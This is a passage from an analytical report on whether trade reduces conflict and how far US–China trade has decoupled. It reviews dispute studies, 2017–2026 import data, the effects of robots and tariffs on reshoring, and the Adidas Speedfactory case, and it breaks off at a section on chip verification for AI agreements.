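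## Evidence on whether trade prevents conflict

Automation that ended most trade would make conflict more likely only if trade had been helping to prevent it. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure that effect since about 1980, mostly by comparing pairs of countries year by year to test whether those that traded more had fewer armed disputes. They adjust for other influences, such as a shared border or an alliance.

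Most researchers take their data on disputes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database. It counts threats, shows of force and attacks as well as wars, which it defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 military deaths. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) found 1,178 disputes, only 90 of them wars, among about 267,000 yearly observations of country pairs from 1976 to 2014. The statistics therefore mainly cover smaller incidents, such as troop movements and border clashes.

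### How to measure dependence

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, studied nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992. They report that when both countries depend economically on their trade with each other, their yearly chance of a dispute is 43% lower than a typical pair's. They estimate a slightly smaller effect for democracy, with a 33% lower chance if the less democratic country in a pair is more democratic by one standard deviation.

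*Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) found that low to moderate trade dependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence went with more. Dependence had no effect on the number of wars. The study used 14,341 observations between 1870 and 1938, which included 270 disputes and 14 wars.

Oneal and Russett's study and Barbieri's cover different years and define dependence differently. Oneal and Russett divide the trade between two countries by GDP, as Oneal, Oneal and colleagues (1996) did earlier. Barbieri uses the share of a country's total trade that is with one partner. If two countries have the same GDP and trade the same amount with a partner, they are equally dependent on it by Oneal and Russett's measure, but the one that trades less overall is more dependent by Barbieri's.

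| Country | Total trade | Trade with its neighbour | Neighbour's share of GDP | Neighbour's share of total trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20 | 16 | 1.6% | 80% |
| Open | 800 | 80 | 8% | 10% |

The open country is five times as dependent as the closed one by the GDP measure, but the closed country is eight times as dependent as the open one by the trade-share measure. The GDP measure seems better for testing whether countries avoid conflict for fear of losing trade, because losing all trade with its neighbour would have little effect on the closed country's economy.

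Gartzke and colleagues also suspected that Barbieri's measure explained her result. They add that Oneal and Russett compared the two approaches and found that trade raised conflict only among pairs of countries with little occasion to fight. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) reran rival versions of the test on data from 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

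Neither measure captures vulnerability very well. American purchases of Chinese rare earths look negligible by both, despite the magnet shortage of 2025.

Trade may also be the wrong economic tie to measure. When Gartzke and colleagues added capital and monetary links to the kind of data Oneal and Russett had used, those links were usually statistically significant, while the effect of trade was marginal or disappeared. Not every financial link seems to help, though. Gartzke and colleagues cite earlier work by Mark Gasiorowski in which short-term capital flows were associated with more conflict and trade with less.

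### Does peace cause trade?

Countries that expect to fight tend to trade less beforehand, and this reverse causation can make trade look better at preventing conflict than it is. For example, if two governments start to quarrel over a border, exporters on both sides might look for safer customers. If the armies clash four years later, the data would show a fall in trade followed by a conflict, even though the expected conflict caused the fall in trade.

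Conflict reduces trade, but researchers disagree about how much. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade policy in the shadow of war*, cites one study covering 1870 to 1997 in which war cut trade between the countries fighting by 85%, and another in which it fell by about 38%. The smaller figure comes from data that start in 1950, after both world wars, and include minor incidents. In Oneal and Russett's work, a dispute reduces trade by only 8%. Even quarrels with no risk of war can reduce trade, as when trade between France and the United States fell by about 9% after France opposed the invasion of Iraq.

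Political conflict also seems to be reducing trade between the United States and China. *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening relations since 2015 have put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide, half of it between these two countries. Routine diplomatic hostility had no measurable effect on trade, but trade wars and military conflict both had large ones. A future study that found less US–China trade alongside more disputes would have to separate the effect of disputes on trade from any effect of lower trade on disputes.

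Researchers have tried several ways to separate trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade. Oneal and Russett found that two countries' past trade helps predict their current disputes, even after accounting for their past disputes. This test is better than comparing trade and disputes in the same year, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because firms can anticipate disputes years ahead and reduce trade beforehand.

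Other researchers adjusted for how long a pair had been at peace, and in one such study the benefit of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett object that a long peace may itself result from trade, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other simultaneously and found that conflict reduces trade but trade doesn't reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett responded to this study and another with the same result in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). They argued that one of the two did not adequately control for countries' size or power. Powerful countries trade a great deal and also get into many disputes, because they have interests in many places. If researchers don't allow for this, trade looks more dangerous than it is. With better controls,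 they found that trade does reduce conflict.

Hegre and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to doubt the earlier result. If leaders know that violence will cost them trade, they should take the loss into account before using force. That loss can be large next to the other costs of a war. Thoenig cites an estimate that lost trade added roughly a third to the cost of the Second World War for the countries that fought.

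### Evidence from cheaper air freight

The best way to avoid reverse causation is to find a change in trade that had nothing to do with politics. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fall in air freight costs between 1962 and 2014, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS that one of the study's authors co-wrote. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper air freight made little difference to trade between them.

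Disputes became rarer among country pairs like Lithuania and Iraq relative to pairs like Germany and Norway, as expected if trade prevents conflict. Doubling trade reduced the probability of conflict by roughly 30% and made governments less likely to see each other as rivals. Feng and colleagues found a similar result using the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

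This evidence is especially relevant because automation is also a technological change that would affect trade, though by reducing it. If the relationship works in reverse, halving trade would raise the probability of conflict by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). For example, it would raise a pair of countries' yearly chance of a dispute from 1% to 1.4%.

That calculation is uncertain because Feng and colleagues mostly observed trade growing, and the habits and contacts that trade created might outlast it. Cheaper flights also carried students, tourists and diplomats, so part of the 30% may be due to people meeting rather than to trade in goods.

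According to CSIS, the largest reductions in risk were in East and South-East Asia, including China. This supports Christensen's view that cross-border production accounts for much of East Asia's peace. He notes that the last military clash in the South China Sea was in 1988. But trade can't explain all of that peace. In 1993, when the region's countries still traded little with each other, the region had already gone 14 years without a new war between states.

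### Trade with everyone else

A country that trades with many partners can more easily replace any one of them. Suppose a country buys $50 billion of goods a year from its neighbour. If it has few other suppliers, replacing those goods might cost an extra 40%, or $20 billion. If it already buys from dozens of countries, the extra cost might be 5%, or $2.5 billion. Losing the same trade in a war would therefore cost it much less in the second case.

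Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, put this into a bargaining model similar to the $100 example from the section on trade ties, in which trade left the risk of war unchanged. In their model, the leaders choose the negotiating procedure that serves both countries best, whereas in the example one state makes a single offer. The more the two countries would jointly lose from war, the more likely they are then to settle. Trade between them therefore reduces the risk of war, while trade with others increases it.

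They tested this on disputes between 1950 and 2000. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated the yearly chance of a dispute in 2000 and then recalculated it with trade set back to its 1970 level:

| Trade levels | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Their trade with all other countries as in 1970 | 3.41% |
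| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by 21%. The effect was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington is about 11,000 kilometres from Beijing. The evidence that trade with other countries raises the risk is also stronger than the evidence that trade between two countries lowers it. The second effect was only weakly significant in the study's preferred test, and it disappeared when the researchers compared each pair only with itself over time.

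Using data from 1976 to 2014, Ito could not reproduce the effects of trade between a pair of countries or of their trade with others when measuring trade four years before the disputes, as Martin and colleagues had. Both effects appeared when Ito used trade from the same year, but that leaves the problem of reverse causation. Ito also found apparent errors in a variable that Martin and colleagues had used to address reverse causation, and their method no longer worked after Ito corrected them. However, Ito counted only disputes in which a country used force, whereas Martin and colleagues had also included shows of force. When Martin and colleagues tried the narrower definition, the effect of trade between the pair lost its significance, but the effect of trade with others remained significant.

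The economists Lee and Pyun find that trade between two countries promotes peace between them, and so does each country's openness to trade with the rest of the world. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), bases this on 243,225 observations from 1950 to 2000. Trade between the two countries matters more for neighbours, while openness to the world matters more for countries that are far apart. The Cato Institute suggests that trade with the rest of the world may discourage war because other countries prefer peaceful trading partners, so a country at war may lose trade with them too.

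The crux seems to be whether a war also cuts trade with neutral countries. The long-run study that Thoenig cites found a 12% drop, while Martin and colleagues found almost none. A war between the United States and China would probably greatly reduce both countries' trade with others, since many countries would face pressure to take sides. The prospect of losing trade with American allies might therefore restrain Beijing even if robots had replaced most of its sales to the United States.

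### What the estimates imply for the United States and China

Ito found that trade restrains democracies more than other governments. This may be because voters and firms can punish an elected government for fighting a valuable partner, whereas the Chinese Communist Party doesn't need to win elections. Ito estimates that doubling trade between two democracies lowers their yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.05 percentage points. Ito considers this small, but it is about a ninth of the average risk in the data. Ito's coefficients imply that the effect is only about a quarter as large when one country is authoritarian, as with the United States and China.

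About three-fifths of the effect remains for supply-chain links, meaning parts from one country that end up in the other's exports. If that difference is real, replacing imported washing machines would harm peace less than replacing the parts that American and Chinese factories buy from each other.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) models disputes between the United States and China. Each government states how much it would lose in a war, and the one with more to lose makes a concession to keep the peace. In the model, China's concession in the mid-1990s was equivalent to 0.2% of American consumption. It shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, and by 2015 it had disappeared. Trade had made war less likely but had also weakened the American bargaining position.

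Tariffs reverse both effects. In the model, the best US tariff on Chinese goods is 13% if Washington ignores the risk of war and 8% if it takes that risk into account. The best tariff returns to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60%, because a country that expects war gains more by preparing for it.

In the VoxTalks podcast episode *The Safety Paradox*, Isabelle Mejean estimates that raising American tariffs by 20 percentage points increases the probability of war by 2%. If that means 2% of a risk already close to zero, the increase is tiny, though a war between the United States and China would be catastrophic. The estimate comes from a model by Mayer and colleagues that assumes trade reduces the risk of war and uses current trade data to calculate the size of the effect, so it isn't independent evidence that trade prevents war.

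Decoupling might also reduce the risk of war by showing resolve. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, which draws on a 2026 paper by Besancenot and Vranceanu, describes the cost of decoupling as a way for the United States to make its defence commitments credible. Automation would weaken this signal. If American firms leave China because robots are cheaper, Beijing learns nothing from their departure about what Washington would sacrifice in a crisis.

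### Wars that trade did not prevent

Europe in 1914 is the usual counterexample to the idea that trade brings peace. Britain and Germany were among each other's most important customers, and trade had been growing for decades. The war shows that extensive trade can't guarantee peace, but it doesn't show that trade had no effect, because Europe's great powers had not fought each other since 1871.

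The war also began between two countries that had partly decoupled. Austria-Hungary bought most of Serbia's exports until 1906, when it closed its border to Serbian livestock in a trade dispute. Serbia found other buyers and became much less dependent on its neighbour. Martin and colleagues would expect that to make Serbia less willing to give way. But Austria-Hungary, which had never depended much on Serbia, started the war. Germany then joined, partly because its leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, a fear that trade does little to ease.

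Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is better evidence for Copeland's argument that expectations of trade matter. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. This dependence did not stop Japan from invading China in 1937, but it gave Japan a strong reason to avoid war with the United States while the oil kept coming. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan then had little American trade left to lose, and its oil reserves would run out within about two years.

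The case also shows that findings can depend on when researchers measure trade. Researchers who used trade figures from four years earlier would count the war as evidence against the claim that trade prevents conflict, because a dependent country went to war anyway. Those who used figures from the time of the attack would count it as evidence for the claim, because the countries hardly traded by then.

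Automation would not put China in the position Japan faced under the 1941 oil embargo. An oil embargo can stop an army within a couple of years, whereas a country that loses export customers to automation abroad has time to find new ones or sell more at home. A sudden ban on chip or energy exports to China would be a closer parallel.

Russia was supplying about 45% of the European Union's gas imports when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Many Europeans had hoped this trade would restrain Moscow. ESSEC Knowledge argues that it instead became a weakness Vladimir Putin hoped to exploit. The invasion is good evidence that trade with rich customers does not stop a government from attacking a third country. But Russia did not attack Germany or any other EU member, so a standard statistical study would count Russia and Germany as trading partners that avoided war.

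Trade between Russia and Ukraine had fallen sharply before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Thoenig reports that Russia's share of Ukrainian exports dropped from 25.7% in 2012 to 9.9% in 2016, after the conflict of 2014. This sequence fits the liberal view that less trade makes war more likely, but the earlier fighting had caused the fall in trade.

For the United States and China, Taiwan is the most obvious third party. Even if trade makes both governments reluctant to fight each other, it might not prevent a Chinese attack on the island, especially if Beijing expected Washington to stay out.

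### Disputes and agreements

None of these statistical studies measures whether governments sign or keep technology agreements. Two countries that never threaten each other count as a success for trade even if they refuse to negotiate about anything. The United States and the Soviet Union had many armed disputes during the Cold War, yet they also signed arms agreements. We therefore can't infer from a 30% lower chance of conflict that an AI agreement is more likely.

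Military spending may be a closer parallel to an AI race. Thoenig shows that since 1960 it has tended to fall as a share of GDP while world trade has grown. That is only a correlation, and the end of the Cold War probably explains part of it, since it both let governments cut their armies and opened new markets.

Mayer and colleagues report that Liu and Yang found that countries negotiate more when they depend unequally on each other's exports. Unequal dependence could encourage governments to talk, but the extra negotiation could also mean that the stronger side is making more demands. We can't tell from the number of meetings whether the weaker side wants the result.

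Governments have also signed trade treaties in the hope of improving relations. Martin and colleagues mention the Anglo-French treaty of 1860, meant to ease tensions, and the South American bloc Mercosur, which Argentina and Brazil helped found in 1991 partly to curb the power of their own armed forces. But in these cases the wish for better relations came before the trade.

The work closest to issue linkage is Yousef and Sheldon's (2026) study of rivals that claim the same territory as part of their homeland. They argue that peace agreements in such disputes depend on economic arrangements for reinforcement, and examine whether free trade agreements can provide it. An AI agreement might need similar support, but a secret training run is harder to detect than troops crossing a border.

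## How far the two economies have separated, and how much is due to automation

Direct trade between the United States and China has shrunk a lot since 2018. The two economies have separated less than the drop in direct trade suggests, because many Chinese parts now reach American buyers through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Robots seem to account for little of the change so far.

### China's share of American imports

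China supplied 21.8% of American goods imports in the 12 months to March 2018, just before Trump's first trade war with China (Fortune, 2023, from Census Bureau data). From January to July 2026, it supplied 7.5%, or $156.4 billion of $2,079 billion (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026*, 2026).

| Period | China's share of US goods imports |
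|---|---|
| 12 months to March 2018 | 21.8% |
| 12 months to July 2023 | 14.6% |
| 2024 | 13% |
| 2025 | 9% |
| January–July 2026 | 7.5% |
| September 2026 | 8.9% |

The annual figures come from the logistics company DHL, as reported in *Chinese Share of US Imports Halves to 9%* (East & Partners, 2026). The September figure comes from *Mexico’s Exports to the US Soared 40 Percent in September* (Carbajal, 2026) and covers a single month.

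China's monthly share of US imports has risen and fallen with the trade war. It was 14.8% in September 2024 and 7.1% in May 2025, after the April tariffs, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Share of US Imports Falls to 7% as Vietnam Closes in* (2025). It was 6.6% in January and February 2026, as Mexico News Daily's *One country is winning the US-China trade war* reports, and then climbed to 8.1% in July and 8.9% in September. Some of that rise is probably seasonal, since American shops stock up before Christmas. But if automated factories in the US had replaced the Chinese imports, the share wouldn't have recovered by two points in seven months, because companies would have kept using those factories.

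Trade has fallen just as much relative to the size of the two economies. Two-way trade was about 3% of American GDP and 5% of Chinese GDP in 2017. At the pace of early 2026, it would be a little over 1% and about 2%. Each country's dependence on the other has therefore more than halved by the measure that Oneal and Russett used. If the estimate by Feng and colleagues also holds when trade falls, the 40% fall in the dollar value of trade would raise the chance of a dispute by about 30%, though from a low starting point. That calculation counts only direct trade.

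American sales to China were $65.2 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, while imports from China fell 19%. About two-fifths of those sales were what the Census Bureau calls advanced technology products, such as aircraft and electronics. China sold the United States $26.7 billion of such products, down from $38.5 billion, so trade in this category was nearly balanced. Most of what Americans still buy from China is more ordinary goods, such as toys, furniture, appliances and machine parts.

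Robots could let the United States make many of the goods it now buys from China, but they would not reduce China's need for American soybeans, which it uses as animal feed. At Busan, China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. Automation could in time help China replace American aircraft parts and medical equipment with its own, but the obstacle there is know-how more than the cost of labour.

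China has also become less dependent on American customers. About 19% of its exports went to the United States in 2018 and about 11% in 2025, according to Chinese customs figures. Its total exports grew anyway, and its trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion in 2025. An American threat to close that market therefore probably has less influence on China than it did in 2018.

### Where the trade went

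Production mostly moved to other foreign countries, whereas it should have moved to the United States if robots had caused the fall. NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026) summarises a study by Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor that followed more than 5,300 categories of goods from 2017 to 2025. Total American imports grew by 5.7% a year between 2017 and 2024. Vietnam and Mexico each increased their share of those imports by more than three percentage points, and Taiwan's share rose by a similar amount. Countries outside the 20 largest suppliers gained very little.

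The three winners took over different kinds of work:

- Vietnam gained mostly in labour-intensive goods, including many that it had not sold to the United States before.
- Mexico sold more of the goods it already exported, especially those made to a buyer's specifications, where it helps to be close and to have a trade agreement.
- Taiwan's gains were overwhelmingly in computers and semiconductors, in which it was already strong.

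Vietnam's gains are the hardest to explain by automation, because companies found cheap workers elsewhere to make labour-intensive goods. If robots were replacing such workers, these are the goods whose production should return to the US.

The shift continued in 2026. The table shows American goods imports from five suppliers in the first seven months of each year, in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
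|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 309.3 | 358.7 | +16% |
| Taiwan | 101.5 | 162.3 | +60% |
| China | 194.0 | 156.4 | −19% |
| Vietnam | 106.3 | 149.6 | +41% |
| Thailand | 46.9 | 80.9 | +72% |

Mexico sold the United States more than twice as much as China did, for the first time since at least 2001, according to El Economista's *México alcanza participación récord de 17.4% en las importaciones de Estados Unidos* (2026). Much of the growth in Mexico's and Taiwan's sales came from new demand for computers rather than from replacing Chinese goods. American imports of office machines, a category that includes computers, rose from $179.5 billion to $337.6 billion as companies built data centres for AI. El Economista notes that Mexico adds little value to the computers it ships.

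American imports other than office machines, drugs and gold fell by about 2% over the same period, a decline masked by the computer boom. The fall is more likely due to companies rushing to import in early 2025 before the new tariffs, which made that year's figures unusually high, than to domestic production starting to replace foreign goods. American manufacturing output was also about the same in 2025 as in 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's index.

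### What the direct figures miss

Data on direct US imports from China overstate the separation, partly because tariffs are a percentage of a shipment's declared value, which gives importers a reason to under-report it. Companies can also send finished goods through a third country and relabel them. In October 2023 Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, tried to correct for both, according to Air Freight News' *US trade data overstates decoupling from China, report says*. Official data showed China's share of US imports down by about eight points since 2018. Gatley attributed about three of those points to under-invoicing and about two to trade diverted through South-East Asia. He estimated that China's real share had fallen from 21% to about 18%.

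Gatley's estimate is three years old, and both the tariffs and the official fall have grown since. Chinese customs data allow a rough update. In 2017 the United States recorded about $505 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only about $430 billion of exports to the United States. In 2025 the American figure was $308 billion (Lazzaro 2026) and the Chinese figure was about $420 billion, so the gap has reversed and now exceeds $100 billion. Parcels worth less than $800 probably account for some of it, since they entered duty-free until 2025 and American statistics largely left them out.

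In the Chinese data, China's share of American imports fell from about 18% to about 12%, roughly half the fall in the American data. Chinese exporters have their own reason to misreport, because declaring a higher value can bring a larger tax refund. The actual fall is probably between the two figures.

Neither country's customs data show the Chinese parts inside other countries' goods. Suppose a Chinese factory sells Americans a television for $300, using $60 of parts from Japan and South Korea. The other $240 is Chinese value added, the share of the price contributed by Chinese workers and firms. The company then moves assembly to Vietnam, where workers add $60, but still uses $180 of Chinese parts. Direct imports from China fall from $300 to zero, while Chinese value added falls only from $240 to $180.

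Between 2017 and 2022, China's direct share of American imports fell from about 21% to 16%, according to *China's Share of U.S. Imports Has Plunged* (2026), a Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions brief on Alfaro and Chor's work. But China's share of the value added in those imports fell only from 15.7% to 15.3%. In several categories containing rare earths, base metals or pharmaceutical ingredients, China's share of American imports rose.

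These value-added figures stop in 2022, before the direct share halved again, so they can't show the effect of the 2025 tariffs. Steven Altman, who directs DHL's research on globalisation at New York University, said in March 2026 that American reliance on China still showed no clear downward trend once Chinese inputs in other countries' goods were counted.

When trade passes through a third country such as Vietnam, the US and China still depend on each other, but each government has less power to put limited pressure on the other. An American tariff on China no longer applies to a television assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts, and Beijing would have to stop selling parts to Vietnam to keep that television out of American shops. In a war, though, Americans would still lose the television, and the Chinese parts maker would lose the sale. The fear of a complete break may therefore have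 weakened much less than the 7.5% figure suggests.

Rerouting reduces vulnerability a little. The Vietnamese factory could switch to Korean parts faster than an American company could find a new factory, if Korean firms make enough.

### How robots can reduce or increase imports

Robots can replace foreign workers, and so reduce imports. They also lower costs for the firms that use them and help those firms grow, and larger firms buy more from abroad. Whether a firm's imports rise or fall depends on how much it grows.

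Suppose an American company makes 1,000 pumps a year, each with $60 of Chinese parts. It then buys robots and makes some of those parts itself, so each pump needs only $45 of Chinese parts. If it still sells 1,000 pumps, its imports fall from $60,000 to $45,000. But the pumps are now cheaper to make. If the company cuts its price and sells 1,500, it imports $67,500 of parts, more than before. Its imports rise if sales grow by more than a third.

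Robots can increase a company's imports while reducing the country's. Suppose the extra 500 sales came from an American rival that also sold 1,000 pumps and used $60 of Chinese parts in each. The company with robots imports more, but the rival's imports fall from $60,000 to $30,000, so their combined imports fall from $120,000 to $97,500. A study comparing companies with and without robots would find that robots increase imports, even though the country's imports fell.

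### What studies of robots and trade have found

Early research found little reshoring. In *Industrial Robotics and the Global Organisation of Production* (2018), an OECD working paper, Koen De Backer and colleagues concluded that robots in rich countries had slowed the movement of production abroad but had not yet brought it back. Bringing a factory back is harder than keeping one at home, because the company would have to abandon its foreign suppliers and a plant it has already paid for.

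Astrid Krenz, Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik (2021) found some reshoring in *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*. They measured it as a rise in an industry's use of domestic inputs relative to foreign ones, and one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 3.5% increase in reshoring activity. But this measure counts any switch towards domestic suppliers, even if the company closes nothing abroad.

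Mexico is a more direct test, because its factories work mainly for American customers. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler compared Mexican areas whose industries were automating quickly in the United States with areas whose industries weren't. One more American robot per 1,000 workers lowered growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The actual increase between 2004 and 2014 was about half a robot per 1,000 workers, so the effect over the decade was perhaps 3%.

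The study found no overall effect on wage employment in Mexico. Areas where robots could easily do the work lost manufacturing jobs through the replacement effect, while other areas gained them through the growth effect.

Studies of companies and of investment mostly find that the growth effect is stronger. In *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity*, Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb (2020) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Those that adopted robots grew, imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. Companies that had not yet moved production abroad drove this result, while those already producing in lower-income countries did not expand there in the same way. American firms that buy from China mostly resemble the second group, so the Spanish average may understate how much robots could reduce imports from China. The study also compares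 companies, so it can't rule out the problem with the pump makers.

World Bank economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Gaurav Nayyar studied plans for new factories, which show where companies expect to produce. In *Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese?* (2019), they found that between 2004 and 2015, factory investment in poorer countries grew faster in industries that used more robots in rich countries. Past a certain density of robots, the relationship reversed. Only 3% of their sample had passed that point, but in another 25% the benefit for poorer countries was already shrinking. If the pattern holds, evidence from early automation will understate how much later automation reduces this investment. The exact threshold is uncertain because so few industries had reached it.

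### Uncertainty and robots together

In *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation* (2025), Marius Faber, Kemal Kilic, Gleb Kozliakov and Dalia Marin find that uncertainty about foreign supply brings production home only where robots make that feasible.

A hypothetical example shows how disruption risk and automation can together bring production home. A foreign part costs $10, and a domestic one costs $18 if people make it or $12 if robots do. A disruption costs the buyer $30 per part. At a 2% chance of disruption, the foreign part costs $10.60 on average, so a company imports it whether or not it has robots. At a 10% chance, the foreign part costs $13 on average, so a company with robots switches to the domestic part, while one without them keeps importing.

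Hamid Firooz, Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu reach a similar view in *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty*, a San Francisco Fed working paper. In their model, uncertainty about trade pushes firms to replace foreign suppliers with domestic ones, and automation makes this easier. But bringing production home doesn't necessarily create jobs or raise wages, because robots do much of the work and the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position.

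Reshoring with robots would therefore add few workers to the groups that lobby for tariffs.

### Adidas brings shoes home, then sends the robots to Asia

Adidas, the German sportswear company, made the best-known attempt to bring labour-intensive production home with robots. Between 2016 and 2018 it opened two highly automated plants, called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta. Shoes usually took months to get from design to shop, because Asian factories made them in large batches and shipped them by sea. Adidas hoped plants close to its customers would cut this to days or weeks.

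Adidas's two plants were each meant to make about 500,000 pairs of shoes a year. Together that would have been about one in 400 of the roughly 400 million pairs the company was selling. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both plants by April 2020 and use their methods at suppliers in Vietnam and China.

Adidas concluded that the machines were more useful near its suppliers, where people already knew how to make every kind of shoe and the materials were close at hand. Robots are easier to move than a network of suppliers, and once they work in Asia, the home factory loses its advantage.

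Freight also affects which production returns to the US. Washing machines are expensive to ship because they are heavy and mostly empty space. In the earlier example, $40 of freight was enough to bring washer production to Kentucky once robots had narrowed the labour gap to $22. Shoes are light and cheap to ship, so with perhaps $1 of freight per pair, robots would have to remove almost the whole labour gap. The goods most likely to return are therefore bulky ones with few specialised parts, which make up only a small part of what China sells.

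### Robots in China and the United States

China has automated much faster than the United States. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to *World Robotics 2025*, the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. American factories installed about 34,000. China's manufacturing output is less than twice America's by value, so the difference in size explains only a small part of this gap.

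| New industrial robots | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 154,000 | about 295,000 |
| United States | about 40,000 | about 34,000 |

Helper's remark that China runs more robots than the rest of the world combined fits these new installations better than the total number in use. In 2024, China had about 2 million of the world's 4.7 million working robots, a little under half.

The American figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that robots drove decoupling. American firms bought fewer robots in 2024 than in 2018, while China's share of American imports fell by more than a third. The number of robots in use in the United States still grew by about a third between 2018 and 2023, because factories installed more than they scrapped. But about 40% of new robots in the United States in 2024 went to the car industry, and Americans buy hardly any Chinese cars. Americans do buy clothing,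 toys and phones from China, but these are harder for robots to make because they involve soft materials or many small, changing parts.

Robots could strengthen China's position as an exporter. Chinese wages have risen well above Vietnamese ones, which is one reason some assembly would have left China even without tariffs. A factory that replaces workers with robots has less reason to leave. Chinese suppliers sold 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, up from under a third a decade earlier, so a factory there can buy robots locally, often more cheaply, and get them repaired quickly.

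Automation in China might also work against decoupling by increasing the United States' indirect dependence on China. If robots make Chinese motors and circuit boards cheaper, Vietnamese and Mexican factories will buy more of them, and American factories may too. The United States could then import less from China directly while relying on more Chinese parts.

This advantage has limits. Other governments may respond to a surge in cheap Chinese imports with tariffs, as the United States already has. If American factories can buy the same robots, China's lead would depend on its suppliers and engineers, and other countries can develop both over time. The record surplus of 2025 is weak evidence either way, because slow household spending in China also pushed companies to sell abroad.

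### Tariffs and automation compared

Tariffs appear to be the main cause of the fall in direct trade. Alfaro and Chor estimate that an extra tariff of 20 percentage points, the average in the first trade war, cut China's share of imports of the affected products by about five points. The decline sped up after the tariff announcements of April 2025, and companies reacted faster than in 2018–19, probably because they already had plans ready. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions adds that imports moved towards countries facing lower tariffs, a shift that automation in American factories would not explain.

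The size of the effects also suggests that automation explains little of the fall in trade. Direct imports from China fell by 40% between 2017 and 2025, while the study of Mexico implies that a decade of American automation cut Mexican exports by only a few percent. Automation may affect China differently, and newer robots are better, but the effect would have to be ten times as large to explain the fall. Tariffs explain only part of the rest, since export controls, the pandemic, Chinese wages and misreported imports also contributed.

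Tariffs and robots also affect each other, so dividing the fall neatly between them is misleading. Alfaro and Chor find that about 71% of a tariff is passed on to American importers, so a 20% tariff raises the cost of a $100 product by about $14. In the invented example below, a company chooses the cheapest of four ways to obtain a product.

| Source | No tariffs | 20% tariff on China | 20% tariff on both |
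|---|---|---|---|
| China | $100 | $114 | $114 |
| Vietnam | $105 | $105 | $120 |
| United States, by hand | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| United States, with robots | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| **Cheapest** | China | Vietnam | United States, with robots |

With a tariff on China alone, production moves to Vietnam and the robots make no difference. This is roughly what has happened since 2018. With tariffs on both countries, production moves to the United States, but only because robots are available. Without them, the company would go back to buying from China at $114.

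American tariffs now cover more countries, which makes the last column more relevant. The United States put tariffs on most countries in April 2025, and in July 2026 it added new ones on countries that, in its view, do too little to keep forced labour out of their exports. If these tariffs last, automation could start to matter in ways the figures up to 2026 don't yet show. Factories take years to plan and build, so decisions made in 2025 will appear in the trade data only later. The Kentucky washers, for example, are due in 2027.

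Robots are improving too, and full automation of factory work would change the economics of making nearly every product. The studies above mostly cover machines that weld, lift and paint, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if robots could sew a shirt or assemble a phone at low cost.

If the two governments lowered their tariffs, companies would probably buy more from China again, but not as much as before. NBER reports that between 2017 and 2020, companies mainly moved their purchases out of China for products they could quickly source elsewhere. From 2021 they also began to do so for products that depend on specialised parts and long relationships with a supplier, because they had concluded that the tariffs would stay. A company that has paid to train a new supplier in Mexico won't return to its old one in China just because a tariff falls by ten points.

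## How separate chip industries affect verification

Trade in advanced AI chips between the United States and China has shrunk because both governments restricted it, and automation played almost no part. The separation still matters for AI agreements because two governments that agreed to limit compute would each want to know roughly how many chips the other had, where they were and what they were used for. A handful of companies make most of the world's AI chips, and their records contain much of this information, but no foreign company's records cover chips from a separate Chinese industry.

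### Who makes AI chips

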